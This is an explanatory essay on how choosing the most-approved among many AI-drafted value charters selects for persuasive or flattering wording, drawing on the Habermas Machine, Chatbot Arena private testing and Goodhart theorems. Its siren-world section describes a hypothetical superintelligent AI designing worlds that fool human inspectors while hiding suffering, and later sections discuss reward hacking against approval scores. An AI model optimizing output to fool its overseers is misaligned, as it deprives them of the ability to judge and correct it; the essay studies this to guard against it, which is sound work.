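# Limiting selection pressure when choosing among many AI-drafted value proposals

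## AI-drafted value proposals and the problem of picking the favourite

Propose-and-ratify is a way to decide what values an AI system should serve. The AI writes a statement of those values, and people accept or reject it. The statement might be a one-page charter for a public chatbot or, in more ambitious versions, a description of the kind of future that a very capable system should help bring about.

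It would be simpler for people to write the values themselves, as legislators and ethics committees do, but that is slow, and they can only choose among options that occur to them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donor kidneys. Patients, doctors and others debated the trade-offs in public consultations, and the resulting algorithm was widely praised, but the process took 20 years. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem of missing options with the 2016 Brexit referendum. Voters could choose the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, but the ballot offered no compromise that might have had broader support. A language model can draft hundreds of such compromises.

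At the other extreme, people could leave the AI to work out what is good and act on its conclusion. This is quick, but if the system is wrong about what people value, nobody can object before it acts. Even if it is right, the people who must live with its decision never agreed to it. Tessler and colleagues take a similar view of AI mediators in politics, whose statements they treat as proposals for the participants to approve or reject. AI companies have shown some interest in public decisions about AI itself. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews an OpenAI programme that in 2023 funded ten teams to design procedures for public participation in generative AI.

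How strong a safeguard a vote on an AI-written charter provides depends partly on how many charters the AI wrote and how somebody picked the one put to the vote. The ballot paper does not show either of these.

### One charter, sixteen drafts

Suppose a developer wants a charter for an assistant that millions of people will use, and has a language model write 16 drafts. The proposer is the model together with the staff who run it and decide which draft goes forward. Few voters would read 16 charters carefully, so the staff first have a panel rate the drafts. The panel may be a few hundred volunteers, or a second model that predicts how such volunteers would react. A draft's approval score is its average rating from the panel. The draft with the highest score goes to the ratifiers, who vote on whether to make the charter binding. Making n drafts independently and keeping the one with the highest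 approval score is called best-of-n, and here n is 16.

Choosing the draft that a panel rates highest can keep muddled drafts from reaching voters, which is useful because a model's output varies from one run to the next. But the ratings measure how much people like a draft, and people can like a draft for reasons that have little to do with the values in it. Suppose two drafts commit the assistant to exactly the same conduct. One states flatly that the assistant will refuse requests that endanger others. The other begins by complimenting its readers on their decency and describes the same refusals as looking out for one's neighbours. The panel may well rate the second draft higher. Worse, a third draft that admits the assistant will sometimes withhold information from its users might be rated lower for its candour than a fourth that leaves this out.

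This can happen without anyone intending it. Sixteen honest drafts of a charter will differ by chance in tone, emphasis and what they omit, and a panel that picks its favourite also picks whichever of those differences it happened to like. The ratifiers then see only that draft, with no sign of the 15 that were rejected.

Few studies have directly tested this set-up on value charters, so the evidence has to come from related work, mainly on systems that write statements of opinion for groups of people. These statements differ from charters in important ways. For example, a statement about the voting age does not commit an AI system to anything.

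### The Habermas Machine

The existing system most similar to the 16-draft charter is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to help people who disagree find common ground. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatize the National Health Service.

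A session begins with about five people, who each spend five minutes writing a private opinion, 65 words long on average. A language model with 70 billion parameters uses all the opinions to write 16 candidate group statements. A second, much smaller model, which the researchers call a personalized reward model, takes one person's opinion and one candidate statement and outputs a score for how much that person is likely to agree. The scores yield a predicted ranking of the 16 candidates for each person. The Schulze method, a rule for counting ranked-choice ballots, combines these rankings and picks a winner before any participant has read the candidates. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system infers people's preferences instead of eliciting them directly.

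The researchers repeat this simulated election to get several winners, four according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). The participants then read, rate and rank the winners, and the researchers use the Schulze method again, this time on real ballots, to pick one. Each participant writes a critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to generate and select revised statements in the same way as before, and the group ranks those too. Finally, each participant says whether they prefer the best original statement or the best revised one.

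In the charter's terms, the scoring panel is first the reward model and then the group itself. Participants read four drafts, each the winner among 16 candidates, so the statement they go on to critique was selected from 64 drafts. No separate body ratifies the result. The final choice also has no "neither" option, although participants could always give both statements a low rating.

In the comparison with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups. They trained one member of each group as the mediator and promised that person a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediator submitted a single statement, while the machine's had been selected from 16 candidates in a simulated election, so the comparison was not quite like for like. The machine's statements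 were also longer, at about 126 words to the humans' 105, and length affected how participants ranked and rated statements. Tessler and colleagues found that the machine's lead in endorsement remained when they controlled for length. The effect of length is still an early sign that ratings can depend on features of a text other than the position it takes, though a longer statement may also contain more that is worth endorsing.

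The critiques also helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might simply favour something they had worked on, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

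Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points during a session, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. So the statements, or the process around them, changed people's views. A charter that people read before a ratification vote could likewise change the views by which they judge it. The researchers checked whether people's views shifted in the direction of any slant in the machine's statements and found no significant relationship. That is reassuring about political bias in the model, but it leaves open whether selection for approval favours persuasive wording.

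### What the choosing contributes

A predecessor of the Habermas Machine offers an unusually clean comparison of how much of this approval comes from good writing and how much from picking the favourite. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), a model wrote either a single statement or 16, from which a reward model kept the one with the highest predicted approval across the group. Participants agreed more with the selected statements. The effect was statistically significant but small, with a regression coefficient of 0.12, against 0.40 for the earlier step of fine-tuning the model on good examples.

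In the Habermas Machine, by contrast, choosing among drafts seems to have mattered more than writing them. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and report that the simulated election was the part most responsible for statements that groups endorsed highly. The two systems differ in their reward models and in how they combine preferences, so the results do not contradict each other, and both point in the same direction. Writing and choosing are also not fully separate, because human ratings had shaped Bakker and colleagues' model before anyone compared its drafts. They fine-tuned it on statements that earlier participants had rated six or more out of seven for quality.

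The researchers write that they "do not know exactly why the statements are preferred." They thought the selected statements might be more sensible or better written in general, or that participants might have used quality as a stand-in for agreement, which would give confident prose too much weight. They ruled out the possibility that the model had found a style that pleases everyone regardless of content. When they secretly left some participants' opinions out of the model's input, those participants agreed with the result less than the others did, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

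This kind of drafting also has benefits. The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* describes a session from the study's supplementary materials in which five people discussed compulsory voting. The statement that won the first round proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, which none of the participants had suggested. The machine supplied the kind of option that was missing in the Brexit example, and the group chose it. A procedure for ratifying values should not discard such options.

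### Whether sixteen is too few

In a 2026 paper that discusses the earlier experiments and reports no new one, Tessler and colleagues at DeepMind mention 32 candidates, rather than 16, as an example and note that the machine can generate as many as its operators like. They also worry that if the system served very large groups and optimized for endorsement, it might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance." This would be a serious defect in a charter, because a document that avoids offending anyone by leaving questions open leaves the AI or its developer to settle them later.

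Fish and colleagues avoid part of this problem by choosing several statements instead of a single winner. They collected free-text opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and used a language model to distil them into five statements meant to represent the whole group between them. The procedure then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements, and 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". However, the theory behind the method still relies on very strong search, because it assumes a query that returns, out of every possible statement, the one that a given set of people would support most. In practice, a language model only approximates this query, and the model is also used to predict how much people would support a statement.

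A charter usually needs one winner, and Chooi and colleagues ask whether 16 sampled statements are enough to find common ground. They object to the Habermas Machine's voting rule as much as to the number of statements. The rule, the Schulze method, treats near-identical candidates as one so that similar statements do not split the vote. If a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and a statement insulting a minority 1% of the time, and a slight majority of the group prefers the insult, a single insulting statement would beat 99 interchangeable neutral ones.

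In this example, a proposer that writes one draft puts forward the insult 1% of the time. With 16 drafts, the chance that at least one contains the insult is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, and the procedure selects such a draft whenever one appears. With 64 drafts, the chance is 47%. The model is still only 1% likely to write the insult in any given draft, but more drafts give the insult more chances to appear.

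Chooi and colleagues instead recommend a standard called the proportional veto core. Under it, a coalition of 30% of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer some set of alternatives that makes up more than 70% of what the model would write. Smaller coalitions need a correspondingly larger set. In the example, even a small minority could block the insult, because it prefers 99% of the model's output. Meeting the standard to within a tolerance ε takes on the order of 1/ε² drafts, and the researchers prove that no procedure can always manage with fewer. For a tolerance of one tenth, that is roughly a hundred drafts, constants aside, so 16 may well be too few by this measure. The danger of generating many drafts depends on the rule used to choose among them. Under this rule, the extra drafts show what the model typically writes, and hence what each minority may fairly block,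 and the chosen statement need not be anyone's favourite.

Who writes the proposals also matters. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The researchers worry that an agent writing a statement is trying both to express its user's beliefs and to beat the other statements, and that the wish to win may distort the first aim. They compared ten ways of producing a single statement, and none was best both at representing the agents and at giving a policymaker something to act on. The agents' opinions also tended to sound alike. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. A developer who replaced the charter's scoring panel with a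 few dozen such agents might have far fewer independent judges than agents.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014, before any of these systems existed, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made the general argument against searching hard for whatever people will approve. He began by imagining a malicious superintelligent AI whose keepers have confined it to designing possible future worlds and showing them to human inspectors. Any world the inspectors approve comes about exactly as designed. Such an AI would produce what Armstrong called a siren world, which looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering where nobody will look.

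It could do this because the inspectors' criteria are simpler than the thing they are inspecting. Armstrong included in those criteria people's values, the way they follow up a first impression, the summary measures they consult and every trick they have devised for catching a deceiver. Even together, these are far simpler than a universe, so the AI can fill in whatever they don't cover as it likes.

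Armstrong then removed the malicious designer from the argument. If a siren world is possible, it is already among the possible worlds, whether or not anyone designs it. A search through all of them for the one that best meets the criteria can find it even if nobody intends harm.

One objection is that good worlds should be far more common than siren worlds, because it is easier to be happy than to fake happiness, and a siren world has to contain both the misery and the machinery that conceals it. Armstrong took this seriously, and answered that good worlds also compete with marketing worlds, which are designed entirely to score well and need not hide any particular evil. Suppose two planners compete on a happiness scale read by an outside observer, where one looks after free and contented people and the other controls puppets that display whatever the scale registers. The puppets will win,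 because contented people do not spend their days proving to an onlooker that they are content. Adding further checks does not help much, since the search will then favour worlds that are good at passing them.

Armstrong's own remedy was to search less hard, for instance by choosing at random among acceptable worlds. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's limit of three tries is similar. Armstrong thought that a thousand worlds drawn at random would very probably include no siren or marketing world, but no good world either, and that finding a good one might take a trillion. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate the main point, that a wider search raises both the quality of what it can find and the chance of being misled by a siren or marketing world.

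By that yardstick, choosing among 16 drafts of a charter is a very small search. Ratifiers can also read a one-page charter in full, which they could not do with a universe. But they cannot read everything the charter will lead the assistant to do in millions of conversations, so what they inspect can still differ from what they get. Even so, a siren charter, one whose clauses hide a catastrophe by chance, is implausible at n = 16. The marketing effect is much more plausible, because it needs only a draft whose wording makes its values seem a little better than they are.

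Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future give 2²⁵ combinations, about 33 million. Armstrong considered that few enough to be fairly safe, provided that none of the options was itself an AI optimizing for the inspectors' criteria. A model that drafts charters may come close to breaking this condition. DeepMind trained the model that writes statements for the Habermas Machine on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and developers of commercial chatbots also train them on human ratings. If such a model writes 16 drafts, counting only the drafts will understate the total selection for approval, because training has already selected for it.

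## Counting how much selection a procedure applies

Training for approval is hard to measure, so it is better for an audit to begin with the choice among finished drafts. If the developer reports that the panel's favourite of 16 charters went to the vote, an auditor needs a reference point to say how severe that selection is compared with a choice among three or a thousand. The natural reference point is the base distribution, which is all the charters the model might write from the same prompt, each with its probability. A developer who sends out the first draft unread applies no selection pressure, because that draft is a draw from the base distribution. Picking a favourite moves the result away from the base distribution, and there are several ways to measure how far.

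### Bits, nats and a worst case

The crudest measure of selection is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to name the winner. For n drafts this is log₂ n answers, or bits, so choosing one of 16 drafts takes four bits. Bits are useful because they add up when a procedure chooses in stages. But they give only an upper limit on how much selection was applied. Naming the winner of a lottery among the 16 drafts also takes four bits, even though the result is no different from a single unselected draft.

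The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how much selection changes the distribution of final drafts. It is the average, over the drafts the procedure might choose, of the logarithm of a draft's probability of being the final result divided by its probability in the base distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. Choosing a draft by lottery gives a KL of zero. Researchers usually put KL on the horizontal axis when they plot how quality changes under selection.

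The standard formula for how much selection best-of-n applies is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, each possible draft is assigned a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores below it. With n = 16, a draft at rank u is selected only if the other 15 all fall below it, which has probability u¹⁵. Any of the 16 drafts could be the one at that rank, so selection multiplies the probability of a draft at rank u by 16u¹⁵. A draft at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and a draft of median rank becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only drafts in roughly the top 17% become more likely. Averaging the logarithm of 16u¹⁵ over the selected drafts gives log 16 − 15/16 = 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats.

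Part of the difference between 4 bits and 1.84 nats comes from the units, since 4 bits is 2.77 nats. The rest arises because best-of-16 doesn't always pick a draft from the best sixteenth of the base distribution. A rule that always returned a random draft from that sixteenth would score the full 2.77 nats, but 36% of the time a batch of 16 contains no draft that good, so the winner comes from lower in the distribution. For best-of-n, the shortfall approaches one nat as n grows and never exceeds it.

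Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which much of the literature had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the model produces. Long charters almost never repeat word for word, so the formula should be close to exact for them.

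The counterexample still matters for charters. Suppose a model's drafts take one of two positions on when to refuse a request, each equally often, and otherwise differ only in presentation. Choosing among them can apply at most 0.69 nats of selection to the position. With 16 drafts, at least 1.14 of the 1.84 nats must then apply to wording, tone and order, and with 1,000 drafts at least 5.2 nats must. When drafts differ little in substance, generating more of them mostly adds selection on style.

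The third measure is the largest factor by which any draft's probability can grow. With n drafts, this factor is at most n. A charter can win only if the model writes it, and the chance that it does so in 16 tries is at most 16 times the chance in one. This holds for any way of choosing among independent drafts, including a vote. The statistics paper *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) gives the general rule that if no single outcome becomes more than r times as likely, no group of outcomes does either.

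The factor is the right measure for rare disasters. If one draft in 10,000 contains a seriously harmful clause, best-of-16 will select such a draft at most 16 times in 10,000, however much the panel likes it. For best-of-1,000, the limit is one time in ten. In Chooi and colleagues' example, choosing among 16 drafts raised the chance of selecting the insulting statement from 1% to about 15%, close to the limit of 16%.

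| Drafts compared | Bits to name the winner | KL from the base distribution, at most | Growth in any draft's probability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.43 nats | 3 times |
| 16 | 4 | 1.84 nats | 16 times |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 5.91 nats | 1,000 times |

The first and last measures give the same information on different scales, since 16 is 2⁴. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives limits for a family of divergences that connects these measures to KL. Divergences further along the family put more weight on the drafts that gained most, and the limit rises from the KL formula towards log n. Going from 16 drafts to 1,000 roughly triples the average shift but multiplies the worst case by more than 60, so reporting only KL can make a very wide search look modest.

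### Adding up the stages

In the two-stage procedure that Chooi and colleagues describe for the Habermas Machine, the reward model chooses one statement from 16, which takes 4 bits, and participants then choose among the winners of four such runs, which takes 2. The total is 6 bits, the same as for choosing one of 64 drafts in a single stage. The reward model's 4 bits count only once because the final statement came through only one of the four runs. The growth factors multiply, so the limit is 16 × 4, or 64.

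KL does not always add across stages, because the total depends on whether the two stages select for the same things. If the participants' preferences matched the model's predictions exactly, the two stages would be equivalent to a best-of-64, with a KL of 3.17 nats. If their preferences were unrelated to the predictions, the total would be 1.84 + 0.64, or about 2.5 nats. The higher figure is probably closer, because the researchers trained the model to predict what participants would prefer.

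The same arithmetic works for any procedure that chooses among independently written drafts. A stage that keeps one option in k adds log₂ k bits, whoever does the choosing. Drafts written in response to criticism need separate treatment, because the criticism carries information about what people will approve.

### Selection before the final batch

A developer can truthfully report choosing from 16 drafts, which is 4 bits of selection, and still have applied much more. Suppose the staff first tried eight prompts and kept the one whose charters they liked best. That adds 3 bits, taking the combined output of all eight prompts as the base distribution. If they then ran the batch of 16 four times and kept only the most popular batch, that adds another 2. The total is 9 bits, equivalent to choosing from 512 drafts. Even this may be too low, because people who rewrite a prompt after reading its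 output learn from each attempt. Developers may leave out these steps without meaning to, since few people keep a record of the prompts they abandoned.

An auditor with access to the model and the final prompt can check for some undisclosed selection by comparing the chosen charter with fresh drafts. Beirami and colleagues show that the winner of a best-of-n beats a single fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 75% for three drafts and 94% for 16. These limits apply to the average over many repetitions, but a single charter can also be informative. If the developer claims to have picked it from three drafts, and the panel rates it above 999 out of 1,000 fresh ones, the claim is doubtful, because the best of three drafts would rate that highly only 0.3% of the time. This check can detect discarded batches but not selection among prompts or during training, because the fresh drafts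 share the same prompt and training.

Training is the hardest part to count, and Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine in several rounds. One could add the KL between the trained model and its predecessor to the total, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using KL to compare optimization methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards a higher score, produced far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a model raise KL without affecting the score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour greatly.

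The score was a better common scale. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the score that each was maximizing. Their study used simulated preferences and answers to general instructions, so the result may not carry over to charters. But it suggests that a developer could have the panel rate unselected drafts from the model before and after its approval training, and publish the difference.

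### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of uncounted selection is in chatbot rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, converts the votes into a rating for each chatbot. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants and published only their favourite's score.

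Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. According to the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second. If all 27 were candidates for that place, the choice took 4.75 bits, slightly more than the 4 bits for choosing among 16 drafts.

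People disagree about how much this inflated the scores. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at Cohere, a company with its own models on the site, ran a simulation and two small tests. The paper reports the simulation's results inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. In the first test, they entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. In the second, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

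Arena replied that the gap between the identical entries was within the margin of error, which is correct, as each score could be off by about 20 points. The margins in the second test also overlap slightly. Arena's own analysis put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena also said that every provider may test variants, under a policy published in March 2024. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the simulation mixed up two reasons why one variant can beat another. It can win by luck, which they agreed is a bias, or because voters prefer it, which is what the test is meant to detect.

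When a panel chooses a charter, a draft can win through luck or because it flatters readers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect of luck the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item. New ratings correct for this effect, and the operators' figures suggest that it is small with thousands of votes. New ratings don't correct for flattery, because new readers will probably prefer the flattering draft too. The Decoder reported that the operators told critics that if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That defence is reasonable for a site that exists to measure preferences, but weaker for a vote on a charter, where the rating only stands in for the merit of the values.

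Private tests also give companies training data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of the site's prompts it received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues then trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. With no Arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model on a set of Arena-style questions. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that the comparisons used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. The result is still a useful warning for charters, because a proposer could similarly train a model on a panel's past reactions and then truthfully report that it had written only one draft.

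Arena has since changed its score labels more than its rules for providers. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the score, but the label doesn't show how many variants the published model beat.

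### What a proposer should disclose

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every result permanently, with no option to retract, and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. The proposer of a charter could meet a similar standard. It helps to announce the number of drafts and the rule for choosing before any drafting starts, because outsiders can check a promise more easily than a recollection. Before the vote, ratifiers should then have:

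- the name and version of the model, what approval ratings went into its training, and whose they were
- the panel's average rating of unselected drafts from before and after that training, if the earlier version still exists
- the final prompt, along with the prompts that staff tried and dropped
- every batch of drafts, including abandoned ones, with the full text of the losing drafts
- for each stage of choosing, how many options went in, how many came out, and who or what scored them
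- all the scores, plus a new score for the winner from people who had no part in choosing it
- any tests on outside readers, such as focus groups or users of an existing product
- changes that staff made by hand after the choice
- the total in bits and the largest growth factor, with a list of the steps, such as approval training, that these figures leave out

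## When the most-approved draft is better and when it is only more persuasive

With a full record of drafts and scores, ratifiers can work out how hard the proposer selected. They still cannot tell whether the selection gave them a better charter, because that depends on why some drafts score higher than others. A simple model splits a draft's approval score, A, into two parts:

A = V + P

V is a draft's merit, meaning how good its values are. P is its persuasive component, the part of its score that it earns through wording, framing or flattery. The panel's ratings show only the total, V + P. Suppose for now that V and P vary independently from draft to draft and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero. A positive V then means that a draft's values are better than those of a typical unselected draft, and a positive P means that it is more persuasive. The model leaves out chance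 variation in a small panel's ratings.

### Dividing up the winner's score

When a draft's merit V and the independent persuasive part P of its score A are both normal, its expected merit is a fixed fraction β of its score. The average of merit times score over all drafts is var(V), the variance of merit, because the persuasive part averages out. Since expected merit is β × A, the same average equals β × var(A). So β = var(V) / var(A), where var(A) = var(V) + var(P).

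The winner's score depends on n. Let e_n be the average value of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows slowly, and never exceeds √(2 log n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates for best-of-n. The winner's expected score is e_n × sd(A), where sd is the standard deviation. Multiplying by β gives

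expected merit of the winner = e_n × var(V) / sd(A)

and putting var(P) in place of var(V) gives its expected persuasiveness.

We can measure everything in units of the spread in merit, so that sd(V) = 1, and assume the proposer writes 16 drafts. If persuasiveness varies as much as merit, sd(P) = 1 and sd(A) = 1.41, and the winner's merit and persuasiveness each rise by 1.25. A panel that judged merit perfectly would have gained 1.77 in merit, so this panel gets about 70% of the possible gain. If persuasiveness varies three times as much as merit, sd(A) = 3.16, and the winner's merit rises by only 0.56 while its persuasiveness rises by 5.0.

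In the second case, a tenth of the winner's score is merit. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) derives the same fractions for medical trials, with a treatment's true effect in place of merit and experimental noise in place of persuasiveness. If the noise is as large as the spread in true effects, one should believe half of a measured effect, and if it is three times as large, a tenth. The option with the highest score is still the best bet in both cases, but it is probably much worse than its score suggests.

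### When persuasiveness does harm

So far persuasiveness has only diluted the winner's merit. But a charter that flatters its readers may also stop them noticing a bad clause, or leave them believing that it settles questions it leaves open. Suppose each unit of persuasiveness does harm worth c units of merit. A draft is then worth V − cP, and the expected gain from picking the winner is

e_n × (var(V) − c × var(P)) / sd(A)

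The number of drafts affects the gain only through e_n, which is positive whenever there are at least two drafts, so the gain always has the same sign as var(V) − c × var(P). If sd(P) = 1, selection helps when c is below 1, meaning that a unit of persuasiveness does less harm than a unit of merit does good. If sd(P) = 3, selection helps only when c is below 1/9.

In this model, selection either helps at every n, and helps more as n grows, or hurts at every n. A developer should write as many drafts as the budget allows in the first case and send out the first draft in the second. But experimenters who select text with reward models have measured quality that rises with n and then falls. The model can produce that pattern only if the persuasive component has more extreme values than merit does, or if the link between merit and score reverses near the top.

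### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) worked out what happens when the error in a score has a heavy tail and what the score is meant to measure does not.

A very high score most likely comes from whichever component, merit or persuasiveness, is more often extreme. If merit is normally distributed, extreme merit gets rare very fast. Of the drafts at least 4 standard deviations above average, fewer than one in 100 reach 5. Suppose that persuasiveness instead follows a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³. Then 75% of the drafts that exceed 10 also exceed 11. A draft could also get an enormous score through great merit, or through a balance of the two, but drafts with ordinary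 merit and extreme persuasiveness will far outnumber both.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, gave the formal version. It needs these conditions:

- V and P are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- P is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If two independent draws of P have a very large sum, almost always one of them is very large and the other is ordinary.
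- V has a much lighter tail than P. The chance that V exceeds t, divided by the chance that P does, shrinks to zero even after multiplying by t^p, for some p greater than 1.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that the average merit of drafts scoring above a threshold t can return to the average merit of all drafts as t rises. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

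The theorem concerns a threshold, but it applies to best-of-n as well. If the threshold is the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from all the drafts the model might write that score above it. As n grows, that threshold rises without limit, so the winner's expected merit also falls back to that of a single unselected draft.

In a numerical example, merit is still normal with sd(V) = 1, and persuasiveness follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that sd(P) = 1. The t distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a power-law tail.

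| Drafts compared | Winner's expected merit, normal persuasiveness | Winner's expected merit, heavy-tailed persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 40 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

At 16 drafts, the heavy tail makes almost no difference. The winner's merit peaks at around 40 drafts, and by 1,000 more than half of the peak gain is lost. The winner's persuasiveness keeps rising, to between 7 and 8 at 1,000 drafts. Selection therefore does harm at any positive c if n is large enough, whereas c had to exceed 1 when persuasiveness was normally distributed with the same spread. At c = 0.1, the winner of 16 drafts is much better than an unselected draft, but the winner of 1,000 is slightly worse.

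A heavy tail can arise simply because some drafts vary more in persuasiveness than others. Neyman mixed equal numbers of trials with noise of 1 and trials with noise of 3, without labeling them. By his formula, a score of 2.5 implies an expected merit of 0.64, but a score of 4.5 implies only 0.52, because a score that high probably came from a noisy trial. Beyond that point, expected merit rises again. When Neyman let the noise level vary continuously, with no upper limit, expected merit peaked at a score of about 2.8 and did not rise again. Among charters, the equivalent of a noisy trial would be a draft in a showy style that delights some panels and annoys others.

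### Thin tails and rating scales

The outcome is reversed if persuasiveness has a thin enough tail. Kwa and colleagues proved that if P is independent of merit, P's tail falls faster than any exponential (as a normal tail does), and merit has no upper limit, then the expected merit of drafts above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

The merit of a one-page charter surely has an upper limit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-n for that case. When the errors are normal and independent of merit, the winner's expected merit never falls as n grows, and it approaches the best possible. When they are independent but heavy-tailed, it returns to the average. Independent errors with exponential tails fall between these two cases, and extra drafts stop helping but do no damage. Suppose half of all drafts are good and half bad, a good one scores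 one point higher, and the errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1. Then no number of drafts will make the winner more than 73% likely to be good.

A rating scale that stops at seven does not rule out the effects of heavy tails, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If readers compress a wide range of enthusiasm into a narrow range of ratings without changing the order, the same draft wins. Gui and colleagues built their test of reward models around this fact. A capped scale helps only if it makes the top drafts tie, so that chance decides among them.

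When scores have heavy tails, best-of-n is still safer than training. Developers often train a model to score highly while limiting its KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues showed that with a heavy-tailed score, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average with almost no divergence by very rarely producing an extremely high-scoring answer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids this severe form of the problem for a broad family of heavy tails. The 16-fold limit on how much any draft's probability can grow also supports this conclusion.

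### When merit and score are linked

If merit (V) and persuasiveness (P) are independent, selection can waste effort but can't make the winner's expected merit worse than average, because a better draft is always at least as likely to win as a worse one. Selection can push expected merit below average only if persuasiveness depends on merit. The harm term c has a similar effect because it makes more persuasive drafts worth less.

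Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish two problems that apply here in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as in the normal model. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a panel's ratings might track merit well among ordinary charters but fail among the most appealing ones, if the surest way to get the highest ratings is to promise everybody what they want.

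Gui and colleagues show exactly when such a reversal matters. The winner's expected merit is a weighted average of the mean merit at each rank in the base distribution, with more weight on the higher-scoring ranks as n grows. It can therefore fall as n grows only if mean merit falls somewhere between the lowest-scoring drafts and the highest. Khalaf and colleagues describe four basic shapes for the winner's expected merit as n grows: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. More complicated curves are possible, but the curve never changes direction more times than mean merit does along the ranking.

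Suppose that merit rises with score except in the top 1% of drafts, which please the panel but have little merit. As with the rare insulting statement, the winner of 16 drafts comes from that 1% about 15% of the time, and the winner of 1,000 almost always does. A panel that judges 99 drafts in 100 soundly can therefore be a good guide for choosing among 16 drafts but a terrible one for choosing among 1,000. Average accuracy, which developers usually report for a reward model, would barely reflect this flaw.

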